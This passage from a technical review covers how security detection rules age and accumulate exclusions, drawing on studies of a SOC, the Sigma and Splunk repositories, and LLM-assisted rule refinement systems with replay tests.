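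The trial is less informative about missed attacks. The researchers had chosen these rules because they could detect attacks in that dataset, and at the SOC's usual rate, 27 days would include only about three incidents. The rewriting also reduced the overlap between rules. In one test with port scans, which attackers use to find open services, ten of the original rules fired but only two of the rewritten ones did.

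A rule that checks whether an attack succeeded can catch more attacks as well as produce less noise. Teuwen and colleagues give an example from their rule-writing workshops, where the task was to detect a web page that reveals a server's configuration. One rule matches the page's usual name in the request, so it fires on failed attempts and misses requests that disguise the name. A better rule matches the page's title in the server's reply. The first rule scores 0.56 and the second scores 1 on a combined measure of false alerts and missed attacks, where 1 is perfect.

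A randomly chosen group of the 60 workshop participants received extra instruction on the principles. Their rules followed the principles slightly more closely (p = 0.04) but did not perform significantly better.

### Which rules found the incidents

Several kinds of rule could contribute to detecting the same incident, so these figures add up to more than 42:

| What the rule checks | Incidents it helped to detect |
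|---|---|
| Lookups of domain names (DNS) | 32 |
| Content of the traffic | 17 |
| Thresholds | 7 |
| Network (IP) addresses | 4 |
| Other | 3 |

Most of the DNS rules' success came from matching specific domain names that attackers were known to use. But the educational institution mainly monitored important machines such as its DNS servers, and more than 90% of its monitored traffic was DNS, so content rules had little chance to detect anything. Even so, ten of the 42 incidents were found without a DNS rule.

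Both very new and very old rules were important. Rules between one and seven days old helped detect seven incidents, and in four of those no other rule contributed. The researchers dated rules by fields such as the last update, so some of these may have been new versions of older rules. In ten other incidents, the only rules that contributed had gone more than two years without an update, and the oldest had gone more than nine. If the SOC had installed new rules a week late and deleted every rule that had gone two years without an update, it could have missed 14 incidents, a third of the total.

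These results come from only 42 incidents at one SOC. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the share that only old rules can detect could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 39%. But they come from two clients with particular sensors, so a SOC that monitors mostly office laptops or factory equipment might get quite different results.

### An old Zeus rule and a different infection

The researchers describe one of the old rules in detail. It was written to detect Zeus, a family of malware that lets criminals control infected machines remotely. The malware has to find its controller, but a fixed address would be easy to block, so some versions use an algorithm to generate a long list of random-looking domain names. The criminals run the same algorithm and register a few of the names, and the infected machine tries the names one by one until it gets an answer. Most attempts fail because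 nobody has registered those names.

The rule looks for these failures. In ordinary words it comes to this:

```
Read:   every DNS reply sent to a machine in $HOME_NET
A:      the reply reports that the domain does not exist
B:      the name is 13 to 32 lower-case letters followed by
        .biz, .com, .info, .net, .org or .ru
Alert if 12 replies with A and B reach one machine within
120 seconds, and at most once in that time
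```

The rule alerts only after twelve failures, so a single mistyped address doesn't trigger it. It matches the form of the names rather than a fixed list, so it still works when the algorithm produces new ones.

Nobody had updated the rule since 2014, and it caused almost no work. During the study, it helped detect an infection. According to the incident reports, the malware generated domain names much as Zeus does, but was a different kind.

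This was probably more than luck. Trend Micro, a security vendor, recommends a similar filter for finding machines infected by an unknown family of malware, although it only detects infections that have already happened. *FANCI*, by Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, trained a classifier on failed lookups and evaluated it on names from 59 algorithms. Many kinds of malware use the method, so a rule that detects it can outlast the malware it was written for. A rule of the same age that matched the address of a Zeus server would probably be useless by now, and a reviewer would have to read both rules to see which was worth keeping.

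### Retiring rules because they are old or quiet

Selecting rules by age is nevertheless common. Cisco, which sells network sensors, uses age to help decide which rules to enable by default. Its policy for customers who put network performance first covers vulnerabilities from the current year or the two years before that have the highest severity score, 10. Some categories of rule are included regardless of age, and in the balanced policy these include rules for communication between malware and its controller, so a rule like the Zeus one would probably stay on. Cisco's *System-Provided Network Analysis and Intrusion Policies* also describes a policy for maximum detection that enables rules even for "old and common vulnerabilities". Cisco's age limits are meant to save processing power and avoid false positives, which is reasonable for a busy sensor, but they aren't evidence that old rules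 have stopped working.

Other proposals concern rules that seldom fire or seldom catch anything. In *9 questions to ask about your SIEM (and what the answers reveal)*, the security company Expel recommends reviewing any rule without a confirmed true positive in the last 90 days, then tuning it, retiring it or explaining why it is still there. The SOC in the Eindhoven study would see about ten incidents in an average 90-day period. Even if several rules detected each incident, most of the 791 rules that fired would fail this test, along with all the rules that never fired. The test would flag too many rules to save much review work, and it would be reckless to retire a rule just for failing it.

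Timescale's *Detection Scorecard* describes a tool with a better safeguard. The tool recommends retiring a rule if its estimated precision, the share of its alerts that are true, is below 10%, or if it hasn't fired at all. But if no other rule covers the same technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, it recommends tuning the rule instead. This would prevent some bad deletions, but two rules can cover the same technique without matching the same attacks. For example, one rule for generated domain names might match only short names, while another matches only long ones. The safeguard also depends on labelling each rule with the right technique, and about 26% of the rules that the Eindhoven researchers inspected did not clearly belong to a single technique.

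A quiet rule isn't necessarily valuable either. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. One method ranked alerts higher if their type had rarely occurred within a day. Measured by how often a true alert ranked above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance, this method averaged 0.48. It scored 0.99 on one set of Suricata alerts, in which only 44 of 9,186 were true, but 0.02 on a set where the attack had caused 98% of the alerts, making its alert types the common ones. These results concern individual alerts over short periods, not rules over several years, but they don't support treating rarity as a general sign of quality.

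A better sign was the number of different rules that fired for the same machine at around the same time. With a one-hour window, this method averaged 0.87. A rule that is weak evidence by itself can therefore help analysts when other rules fire too, and its own record of true and false alerts won't reflect this.

### What to count for each rule

A false-positive rate leaves out most of what a reviewer needs. Consider three invented rules over the same 390 days, where each incident produces one true alert:

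| Rule | Alerts | False-positive rate | Incidents found | Incidents that no other rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7,800 | 99.96% | 3 | 0 |
| C | 7,800 | 99.96% | 3 | 2 |

Rule A has the worst false-positive rate but takes up almost no time, so retiring it would gain very little. Rules B and C each give analysts 20 alerts a day. If nobody can make B more precise, the SOC could switch it off and still detect all three incidents. Switching off C would lose two of them, so the team should keep it running but throttle or rewrite it.

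A reviewer therefore needs to know the workload a rule causes, the incidents it has found and whether another rule would have found them. Whether another rule would have found them can change whenever a rule is retired, so the reviewer has to check the remaining rules again after each removal. Suppose B's only backup is a rule D, which found the same three incidents. Each rule looks unnecessary while the other is running, but with neither, the SOC would have missed all three incidents.

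A zero in either of the last two columns is also weak evidence, because there were only 42 incidents among hundreds of thousands of rule versions. Most rules will find nothing in a given year, including some that would catch an attack the next year. For a rule that found nothing, the reviewer has to judge from its text whether the attack is still possible and whether the pattern would still match it.

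Error rules would be harder to assess this way. The SOC had a written report on each incident, but when an error rule prevents a mistake, there is usually no record that the mistake would have happened. If a full rule store drops its least-used rules, it could lose one as useful as the Zeus rule without anyone noticing.

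## Nine years of exclusions in public detection rules

Switching a rule off is a single visible decision, but a rule can collect small exclusions for years. SOCs rarely let outsiders see their rules, but two large public repositories keep every past version of theirs. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules through these repositories up to April 2026. Of these, 4,204 come from Sigma's repository and were written by practitioners from many organisations. The other 2,655 come from Splunk Security Content, a curated collection for the log-search platform Splunk.

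Long and Evans counted 146,566 revisions, of which only 12,902 changed the detection logic, the conditions that decide whether a record matches. The rest changed things like descriptions and formatting. About 56% of the rules in each repository had at least one logic change, and the median among those rules was two.

Among rules with at least three years of history, about 30% in Sigma and 32% in Splunk's collection had their logic changed more than two years after they were written. One Splunk rule for detecting suspicious uses of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, went unchanged for two and a half years before a maintainer excluded Microsoft's software-deployment client, which had been causing false positives.

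### Rules that widen and narrow

To find out why maintainers changed a rule, Long and Evans gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each version together with the next one and asked it to classify the edit:

| Apparent purpose of the edit | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Fewer false positives | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Both at once | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Unclear from the text | 16.5% | 34.6% |

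By these labels, 29.8% of the Sigma rules whose logic changed and 26.2% of the Splunk ones alternated between edits that widened coverage and edits that cut false positives. Long and Evans take this as a sign that many rules never reach a stable form.

That conclusion is a little strong. The percentages leave out rules that nobody changed, and the rules that changed direction make up about 16% of all 6,859. A little over half of those changed direction only once, which could mean that somebody extended a rule and then reduced the unwanted alerts it produced. Only 503 changed direction more than once.

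One of the 503 is a Splunk rule for new administrator accounts. Windows writes one record when someone creates an account and another when someone adds an account to the administrators group. In one version, either record alone could raise an alert. The next version required both within two hours, and the version after that went back to accepting either one. About 13 months later, a maintainer tried a compromise. The maintainers had no feedback from real SOCs on which form worked better. Long and Evans suggest splitting the rule in two, with a separate queue for each.

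GPT-5 inferred these purposes from the text of the rules. A separate program compared the structure of the rules, and its results nearly always matched GPT-5's on whether a Sigma rule's logic had changed. They matched less often for Splunk rules. But the program can't check why a maintainer made an edit.

Long and Evans also looked for exact reversals, where one revision restores the structure that the previous one changed. In Sigma, the median reversal came after 114.5 hours. The median covers only reversed edits, so it doesn't measure how long an ordinary exclusion lasts.

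### How to recognise an added exclusion

To measure this, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the 8,234 Sigma revisions that had changed a rule's logic, which came from 2,355 rules. They first looked for narrowing by comparing the structure of successive versions, but most of the results they inspected were routine maintenance, such as the removal of outdated syntax.

An edit from November 2021 shows why structure is a poor guide. The rule alerts when a program opens the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. With plain names in place of the file paths, and leaving out six further groups of exclusions, the edit comes to this:

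```
A:      a program opens the memory of LSASS
B:      it asks for one of 24 listed kinds of access
C:      the program is one of
            Windows Task Manager
            the Malwarebytes antivirus service
            the Malwarebytes updater
      +     the Windows host for background tasks
Alert if A and B and not C
```

The maintainer added only the line with the plus sign. Sigma treats a list of values in one field as a single condition, so the rule has the same number of conditions as before, joined in the same way, but it now excludes one more program from its alerts. The tool that Long and Evans used records such an edit only as a changed value, with no indication that the rule became narrower.

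Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore count three things in each version of a rule. $E_p$ is the number of separate exclusion conditions, $E_v$ is the number of values inside them, and $S_p$ is the number of conditions that describe what the rule is looking for. An edit counts as adding an exclusion if

$$\bigl(\Delta E_p > 0 \ \text{ or } \ (\Delta E_p = 0 \text{ and } \Delta E_v > 0)\bigr) \ \text{ and } \ \Delta S_p \le 0,$$

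where $\Delta$ is the change from one version to the next. The LSASS edit passes this test, and so does the exclusion of machine accounts that a maintainer added to the scheduled-tasks rule in December 2022:

| Edit | $E_p$ | $E_v$ | $S_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine accounts, scheduled-tasks rule | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| One more program, LSASS rule (list C only) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 2 |

Of all the edits that passed, 503 (31%) were of the LSASS kind, so a structural comparison would miss nearly a third of them.

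The condition on $S_p$ exists because some exclusions accompany new coverage. In one revision, a maintainer extended a rule to another type of event and excluded events of that type with a certain field empty. The rule detected more than before, and the exclusion only made the new coverage usable.

The test still misses some narrowing. If a maintainer replaces two named programs with the whole folder that contains them, the counts fall, and the test records a withdrawal even though the rule now ignores more. If a single edit removes one exclusion and adds another, the counts don't change. Deleting a duplicate spelling of a path also looks like a withdrawal, although it doesn't change what the rule ignores. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that these errors all make exclusions appear to accumulate more slowly than they do.

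The definition can also wrongly count an edit as narrowing. Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that detects well-known Windows tools running under other names. When maintainers add a tool to the list of targets, they must also exclude its original name. If both additions go into existing lists, $E_v$ rises while $S_p$ stays the same, so the edit counts as narrowing even though the rule now covers another tool.

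### Checking the test by hand

To estimate how often the test is wrong, one of the two researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments. The researcher could judge 58 of the revisions the test had flagged and confirmed 48 of them, a precision of 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904).

Recall, the share of all such edits that the test finds, was about 0.911, but this figure is less certain. The rater reached a decision on only 35 unflagged revisions, and only 13 of those came from the largest group, the 5,861 revisions in which the test found no change to the exclusions. None of the 13 was a missed exclusion, but if 5% of the 5,861 were, recall would fall to about 0.76. By design, this group should contain few missed exclusions, but 13 revisions are too few to confirm that.

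The test doesn't use the maintainers' comments, so they provide a separate check on it. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the comments on flagged edits, compared with 3.0% of the comments on edits that neither added nor removed an exclusion. The test is therefore picking up edits that maintainers make because of noise.

### Five added for every one withdrawn

Over about nine years, the test found 1,642 edits that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. At the measured precision, about 1,359 of the additions would be genuine. Even if every removal were genuine, the ratio would still be about 4.5 to 1.

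Exclusions grew faster than the number of rules. After subtracting withdrawals, added exclusions rose from less than one for every ten rules early on to almost six for every ten by 2026. These additions weren't mainly corrections to new rules, because the median rule was 492 days old when somebody added an exclusion to it.

The 1,642 added exclusions were concentrated in 524 rules, about a fifth of those whose logic changed, and 86 rules received five or more. Of the 559 rules that gained or lost exclusions, 481 ended with more than they started with and only 37 ended with fewer.

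Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's measurements don't fully support their conclusion that detection rules narrow over time. A rule can gain exclusions and new targets in the same year, and their withdrawal count covers only the exclusions. GPT-5 classified 3,289 Sigma edits as widening coverage and 2,401 as reducing false positives. The repository may well detect more than it used to, even though its rules now exclude many more circumstances.

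Sigma's public rule set also differs from that of a working SOC. Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so an exclusion may concern software that most users of the rule have never run. Users can also add their own exclusions, which don't appear in the public files. Since August 2024, Sigma has allowed exclusions in separate filter files that apply to many rules at once, and the study may not have captured those.

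### How long exclusions last

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could follow 1,584 of the additions over time. By the end of the study, the test had recorded a removal for 203 of them, and the other 1,381 were still in force. Many were recent, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each exclusion in the estimate for as long as they could observe it:

| Time since the exclusion was added | Still in force |
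|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

About three quarters of the removals came within the first year. After two years, they almost stopped.

The researchers call 86.7% a lower bound, because their method treats an exclusion as removed when the rule's counts return to their earlier level, even if the maintainer withdrew a different one. But the method can also miss removals. Suppose a rule gains one exclusion in March and another in May, and a maintainer withdraws the March one in June. The count is still above its level before March, so the March exclusion appears to be in force. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 86.7%, but probably not by much, because the test found few withdrawals of any kind.

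One rule alerts when a program loads a Windows library for making backup copies, which both backup software and ransomware do. Maintainers gave it 27 exclusions, and 24 are still in force. Somebody rewrote the other three in a slightly different form, so nobody ever decided that any of the 27 was no longer needed.

For the first 15 months, each exclusion in this rule named a specific program. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded whole folders of installed software and asked users, in a comment, to replace the folders with the exact programs they run. This was a sensible way to publish the rule, since organisations run different software. The folder exclusions were still there three and a half years later, and an organisation that doesn't read the comment gets the broad version.

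One might expect maintainers to be more careful with a rule that has no backup. Sigma's rules carry labels from the ATT&CK catalogue, and 84 of the 329 techniques they cover have only one rule. The researchers could compare 1,339 exclusions:

| Other rules for the same technique | Exclusions | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 63 (89%) |
| At least one | 1,268 | 1,093 (86%) |

A statistical comparison over time found no detectable difference in removals between rules that are the only one for their technique and the other rules (p = 0.49). Only eight rules in the first, smaller group were removed, so its underlying removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%, against 14% for the others. The comparison rules out a very large difference in how maintainers treat these rules, but not a moderate one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore go too far in describing persistence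 as independent of whether a rule is the only one for its technique.

### The missing reason to look again

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose an explanation for this. Analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert. An exclusion stops the alerts for one circumstance, so it also removes what would have prompted someone to reconsider the exclusion. The rule still fires on other activity, so it appears to be working. This explanation fits what practitioners told Vermeer and colleagues about the lack of feedback on quiet rules. An error rule can outlast the failure it was written for in a similar way.

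They present this as an explanation consistent with the data, but did not measure it. The early removals fit, because the person who added an exclusion is most likely to notice a mistake soon afterwards. But they would also fit a more reassuring explanation, in which maintainers quickly correct the bad exclusions and most of the rest are right. Defender's upgrades, for example, may go on removing and re-adding its scheduled tasks for many years. In that case the exclusion should stay, and its age is not a reason to remove it.

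Telling these accounts apart requires knowing what the old exclusions still hide. The Sigma repository can't show this because it contains no alerts, but a similar practice in programming can. Static analysers read source code and warn about likely mistakes, and developers can silence a warning by adding a special comment. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined these comments in ten Python projects. Like the exclusions, the comments accumulated, and developers removed them either fairly soon or hardly at all.

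Pylint, the analyser in that study, can list every warning that a comment is hiding. Of 1,873 comments, 952 (50.8%) hid no warnings, often because somebody had fixed the code and left the comment in place. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. Hu and colleagues also traced 1,537 comments over time and found that 59 later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in total.

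Many of the Python comments concern matters such as naming style, so half of Sigma's exclusions aren't necessarily useless too. But the study weakens the assumption that an exclusion nobody has removed is still needed. It also suggests that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is incomplete, and that somebody has to be responsible for checking. Pylint's users could have asked for a list of useless comments at any time, but the comments stayed anyway.

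### Which exclusions to review first

The additions to Sigma's rules introduced 5,336 file paths or parts of paths, a few of which maintainers have since withdrawn. Reviewing them all is unrealistic, since it would take about 890 hours at an assumed ten minutes each. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest an order for the review based on two properties that a reviewer can read from the text.

Exclusions differ in breadth, with some naming a specific file and others covering a whole folder or loose pattern. They also differ in how easily an outsider could meet the condition. Some apply only to protected system locations, so an intruder would first need special rights on the machine, while others have no such requirement.

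| | Specific file | Whole folder or loose pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No special rights needed | 50.5% | 12.3%: review first |
| Special rights needed | 18.4%: leave alone | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% don't fit any of these groups. The 12.3% is 657 entries, which would take about 110 hours at the same rate. The large group at the top left comes later because each entry covers only one file name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran don't give the group at the bottom right a definite place in the order, but they warn that an intruder who already has elevated privileges would benefit from the exclusion of a whole folder.

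The order covers only file paths, but about 10% of the added exclusion conditions concern network identity and others concern the content of commands. It also doesn't account for the severity of the activity each rule detects. A SOC could reasonably put a specific exclusion in its only rule for credential theft ahead of a broad one in a rule for a minor policy violation.

The text also cannot show whether an exclusion is wrong. A broad exclusion may be right if a company's backup software runs from many places, and a very specific one may have been a mistake from the start. The reviewer has to find out what the organisation runs. Whether an edit narrowed a rule at all is an easier question, but the rater could not answer it from the text in 27 of the 120 revisions examined.

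### Warnings and review dates

Some of this checking could happen when a maintainer proposes the edit. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend warning maintainers if the rule is the only one for its technique, and requiring them to justify any exclusion that is both broad and easy to meet. At least one maintainer already works this way without being prompted, and replaced five loose exclusions with three full file paths in a single revision.

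The coverage warning would have the same weaknesses as Timescale's safeguard for retiring rules, because both rely on the same kind of label. In Sigma's main rule set, 348 of 3,110 rules have no technique label, and at least one is labeled with the wrong technique.

They also propose giving every exclusion an expiry or review date. Some commercial products already support this, including Microsoft Sentinel, which collects logs and manages alerts. An analyst can create an exception directly from a false alarm, and Sentinel then automatically closes matching incidents and records the reason. This exception expires after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a later time. An engineer can also write an exception into the rule itself, which Microsoft describes as more permanent.

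Elastic, another vendor, makes both the expiry date and the explanatory comment optional in its security software. Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions* says that expired exceptions remain visible in a separate list, so a team can see what it used to exclude.

Automatic expiry suits an exclusion for a weekend of maintenance work. It works poorly for the Defender exclusion, because the false alerts would return with the first upgrade after the expiry date. For a lasting circumstance, a review date is better, as long as the exclusion stays in force until someone has checked it. The reviewer will need evidence, and an exclusion that silences the rule completely doesn't leave any.

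Elastic's *Tune detection rules* describes a way to keep that evidence. The team copies the rule before adding the exclusion. The original then excludes the harmless program, while the copy matches only that program and gives its alerts a lower risk score, which keeps them out of the urgent queue.

Suppose the program is a backup tool that sets off the rule 300 times a month on the same four servers. The monthly count and the machine names are enough for a review, so nobody has to open the 300 alerts. If the count drops to zero after the company changes its backup software, the team can remove the exclusion. If a receptionist's laptop appears alongside the four servers, an analyst should find out why.

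## Rule edits tested by replaying past cases

A team that has kept its old records, and knows what each turned out to be, can test a rule edit before it goes live by running the changed rule on those records. A quiet copy of a rule, by contrast, collects evidence about an exclusion only after the exclusion goes live. Replaying records also makes it practical to let an LLM propose edits, because software can discard the ones that do obvious damage.

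*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at a large internet company. The company's rules detect technical faults, not attacks. A typical rule alerts when a program uses more than 40% of its processor capacity. Engineers wrote about 200,000 of these rules by hand, without common guidelines. Many rules overlap, and some have thresholds so low that ordinary activity triggers them.

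### Four kinds of edit and one review step

Every half hour, AlertGuardian groups the noisy alerts by rule, retrieves the company's notes on each rule and prompts an LLM to improve the rule. A review step then checks the new version's syntax and replays past alerts. The edit passes if the rule still raises every critical alert and less than 5% of its alerts are noise. Otherwise, the LLM gets the reason for the failure and tries again. After 30 failed attempts, the rule stays as it was. Engineers make the final decision on edits that pass.

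Yu and colleagues tested this on nine days of data from each of four services, for gaming, office work, media and education. Together the services had 83,073 rules, about 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents. The LLM could make four kinds of edit, and the engineers' decisions on them add up as follows:

| Kind of edit | Proposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rules that do the same thing | 194 | 158 (81%) |
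| Combine rules for similar faults into a more general one | 385 | 111 (29%) |
| Change a threshold | 310 | 76 (25%) |
| Add a time condition | 285 | 30 (11%) |
| Total | 1,174 | 375 (32%) |

Engineers see an edit only after it has passed the replay, and they rejected about two thirds of the edits they saw. Yu and colleagues don't give the reasons for individual rejections, but they suggest that a more general rule or a new threshold can easily go too far, and that time conditions often go wrong when a system's workload varies.

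A clean replay can mislead when an edit adds a time condition to a rule. One of the company's systems restarts a machine every night, which causes a burst of harmless alerts. An obvious edit would silence the rule during the restart. If one restart in ten fails, there is still a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that nine nights pass without a failure. A replay of those nine nights would show the edit removing only harmless alerts, but the edited rule would miss the first real failure.

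The replay also depends on an earlier judgement about which alerts are critical. AlertGuardian makes this judgement with a trained model that detects alerts that keep occurring regardless of the system's state. On the gaming service, the model had an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). If the model misclassifies a critical alert as noise, the replay counts losing that alert as an improvement.

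In a pilot on the gaming service, engineers adopted nearly 100 edits, which removed more than 50,000 false alerts a day from a total of about 300,000. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the edited rules later missed a fault.

### Sorting the errors before writing a patch

The method in *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match for error rules than AlertGuardian, because it starts from wrong decisions rather than noisy alerts. The system audits parcel shipments for a large Chinese delivery company. When someone appeals a finding about who is liable for a damaged parcel, the system recommends approving or rejecting the appeal and assigns the case a category.

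An LLM wrote the first rules from recordings of two expert auditors at work. The team then improved the rules in rounds:

1. **Run the rules** on cases whose correct answers are known.
2. **Classify each error.** It is "missing" if no rule covers the case, "wrong" if a rule covers it but prescribes the wrong decision, and "conflict" if several rules apply and disagree.
3. **Patch the rules.** Errors with the same cause go into one group, and each group gets one patch. A patch can insert a rule, replace one or add an exception.
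4. **Replay earlier cases.** If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, the team discards the patch. This check is a regression gate.

Grouping the errors by cause means fewer edits, and each edit could break something. In the fifth round, for example, six errors had only two causes.

One of those causes was a patch from round three, a rule to reject an appeal if the record contained a code for shared liability. The company's software displays the current code, not the original one, and a reviewer may have changed it while dealing with the appeal. The rule looked harmless in round four, when accuracy was 90%, but accuracy fell to 70% in round five. The team replaced the rule with an instruction to go by the reviewer's words, and accuracy returned to 90%. Each round used only 10 to 20 new cases, so these swings amount to a few cases each, but the team did find a specific mistake behind the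 fall.

Skipping the test can do more damage. An experienced member of staff replaced all 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without first replaying past cases, which would have caught the large drop in accuracy. Five LLMs averaged 66.8% accuracy on 111 cases with the tree and 78.9% with the refined rules. The refined rules had an advantage because those cases had helped to shape them, but the tree also did worse on 40 cases that had not been used to develop either version.

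### From about 70% to 79.6%

Zha and colleagues summarise their main result as a rise from about 70% to 79.6% over eight rounds, but the two figures come from different tests. Five LLMs, given the first version of the rules as text, averaged about 70% on the same 111 cases. A Python program scored 79.6% on 993 other cases.

The program also contains more than the eight rounds produced, because a human curator wrote its rule layers during a 22-day deployment and revised them daily in response to errors. With the eight-round rules as text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 69.8% on the 993 cases, compared with 72.7% for the LLM system that the program replaced. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the curator's additions or from running the rules as code, and Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

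Approving every appeal without reading it is a useful comparison, because auditors approve about three quarters of them:

| Test cases | Approve everything | Python program | Program with LLM fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 1,462 from just before the 22 days | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

The middle row is the fairest test because the curator could not have written rules to fit those cases. The program beats blanket approval there by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. An earlier version of the program scored 77.0% on the same cases, so later edits added only 0.3 points.

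Accuracy slightly understates the program's usefulness, because approving every appeal would catch none that should fail. On the 1,462 cases, the program found 29% of the appeals that auditors rejected, and auditors agreed with 53% of its rejections. The program could help an auditor decide which appeals to check first, but could not replace one.

Auditors still reviewed every case during the deployment, so the program did not replace anyone. The auditors' decisions supplied the correct answers for the tests. Zha and colleagues report a deployment of 3,349 cases, which is the sum of the three test sets. The first two sets date from before the 22 days began, so the total is a poor measure of how many new cases the program handled.

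The last column of the table comes from an experiment with an LLM fallback. Many systems pass a case to an LLM when no rule settles it. This program has code for that, but an earlier step approves all unsettled cases, so the LLM never runs. When the team removed that step in a replay, between 13% and 20% of cases went to Claude Opus 4.6, and accuracy fell on all three sets. The LLM rejected too many appeals. The default approval was right more often because most appeals succeed.

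In the first attempt at this experiment, a network setting blocked every call to the LLM, and the program approved the 993 cases as before. The results therefore suggested that the fallback did no harm on those cases. Anyone who runs a replay should confirm that the part under test ran.

### How much a small regression gate can catch

Zha and colleagues also automated the rounds, with one LLM applying the rules and another diagnosing the errors and writing patches. Eight rounds cost 5 to 10 dollars, compared with about 70 hours of expert work. The automated gate replays the previous round's 15 cases and discards the new patches if accuracy falls by more than two points. Each case is worth 6.7 points, so a net loss of even one case means the patches are discarded.

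Fifteen cases can't reveal much. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of seeing an error that affects a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the replay needs about

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

cases. For a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one case in ten, that means 30 cases. An error that affects one in a hundred requires 300. If a patch breaks 5% of cases, a replay of 15 will contain none of them 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

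A small gate can also reject a harmless patch, because LLMs don't always make the same decision twice. In repeated runs of IBM's agent, the result changed for about 19% of tasks. With that much variation, and if changes in both directions are equally likely, a patch that had no effect would still show a net loss on a 15-case gate about 38% of the time. Running each case several times before and after the edit would help, but would take more compute.

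Even with enough cases, an overall score can rise while results on one type of case get much worse. Zha and colleagues tested their method on a public legal benchmark about hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. The first round of patches raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 55 to 56 correct answers out of 64. But on the 14 cases where the statement was offered for another purpose, correct answers fell from 13 to 8. A gate that checked only the total would have accepted these patches. The next round fixed the regression, but a gate that also checked each type of case would have caught it in the first round.

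The direct evidence for the automated gate is weak. On 139 separate cases, versions with and without it were about equally accurate at approving and rejecting appeals. The version with the gate was about five points worse at assigning the category, possibly because the gate tested only the approve-or-reject decision and discarded patches that improved the categories. The team turned the gate off in the version it chose to deploy. Replay tests may still be useful, but a gate should measure everything that matters about a decision.

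### Merging and removing rules on their record

A rule set also needs a way to shrink. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses an LLM to write text patterns, then runs them without it. In the main experiment, the patterns find personal information such as names, dates and case numbers in European Court of Human Rights decisions where human annotators had already marked it. RuleChef decides whether to keep each patch to the patterns using a fifth of the training examples, which the LLM doesn't see when it writes the patch.

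From time to time, an LLM auditor reviews the whole set. It receives each rule's pattern and its counts of correct and false matches, and it can propose three things:

- **Merge** rules of the same kind that overlap.
- **Tighten** a rule that produces many false matches.
- **Remove** a rule if all its matches are false, if its false matches are more than twice its correct ones, or if it only lists phrases from the training examples.

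The auditor's instructions let it tighten the only rule for a type of information but not remove it. They also protect rules that have never matched anything, because a small sample may not contain the text those rules are meant to find. SOC staff make the same argument for keeping detection rules that produce few or no alerts. RuleChef then tests each merger, tightening or removal on the examples it set aside and reverses any change that lowers the F1 score.

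A final step, however, tests the score without each rule and drops the rule if the score doesn't fall. A rule that matches none of those examples can't affect the score, so this step would remove the rules that the auditor had to protect.

Kovács and colleagues compared several versions of the process, with F1 scores out of 100:

| Version | Dates, quantities and codes | Names, places and other types | Rules |
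|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules, no patches | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Patches without a held-out test | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Patches with a held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| The same, plus LLM coordination and audits, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| The same, plus LLM coordination and audits, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

The held-out test makes the clearest difference. Without it, patches improved one group of patterns but damaged the other, while both groups improved with it. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs can vary by about three points, so the results in the last row are roughly as good as those in the third, with a quarter as many rules. The audits were added along with two other LLM roles, one directing the patches and one criticising the rules, so the reduction in rules can't be credited to the auditor alone.

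One of the rules shows how a perfect record can mislead. A pattern for quantities had two matches in the held-out examples, and both were correct. In the final test it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and the F1 score for quantities was only 5.7. RuleChef has a partial defence against this, the Wilson lower bound, which estimates how low a rule's true precision could plausibly be:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

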